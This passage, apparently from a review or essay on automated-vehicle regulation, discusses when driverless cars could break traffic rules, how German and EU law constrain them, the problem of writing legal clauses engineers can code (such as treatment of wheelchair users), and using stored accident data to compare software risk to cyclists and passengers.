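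### Writing law that engineers can use

Traffic rules rely on people to know when to break them. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) discusses what automated cars would need before they could break such rules to reduce risk, such as by speeding or mounting the pavement. A driver who puts two wheels on an empty pavement to let an ambulance past can trust the police to be sensible about it. Software needs an exact condition for doing the same, such as how certain the car must be that the pavement is empty. German law makes this harder by requiring driverless cars to obey traffic rules, and to stop in a safe place if they could continue only by breaking one.

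Paulo and Kirchmair advise legislators that "Regulation needs to talk to code", meaning that engineers must be able to turn a legal rule into software. Hölzer agrees, but complains that they only hint at how to do it.

The ban on weighting by personal characteristics is hard to apply to wheelchair users, whom the EU regulation lists among the people a car may have to detect. The car is surely allowed to predict that a wheelchair will move differently from a person on foot, and surely not allowed to value the user's life less. But the clause doesn't settle whether the car may estimate that she is more likely to die if it hits her, and the engineer needs to know this before the car goes on sale. One lawyer might call the estimate a fact about the collision, and another might call it a weighting by disability.

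The clauses about passengers leave a bigger gap. They concern emergencies, so they may not apply to a car that always drives slightly closer to cyclists than to trucks, even if this shifts deaths from passengers to cyclists over a billion journeys. To prevent this, a regulator would have to examine a whole fleet's record.

German law already requires the keeper of a driverless car to store some of the necessary data, such as the car's position, speed and acceleration, during accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The federal motor transport authority can collect these records and give universities the non-personal data for accident research. With enough records, researchers could compare how much danger different companies' software poses to cyclists, pedestrians and passengers.
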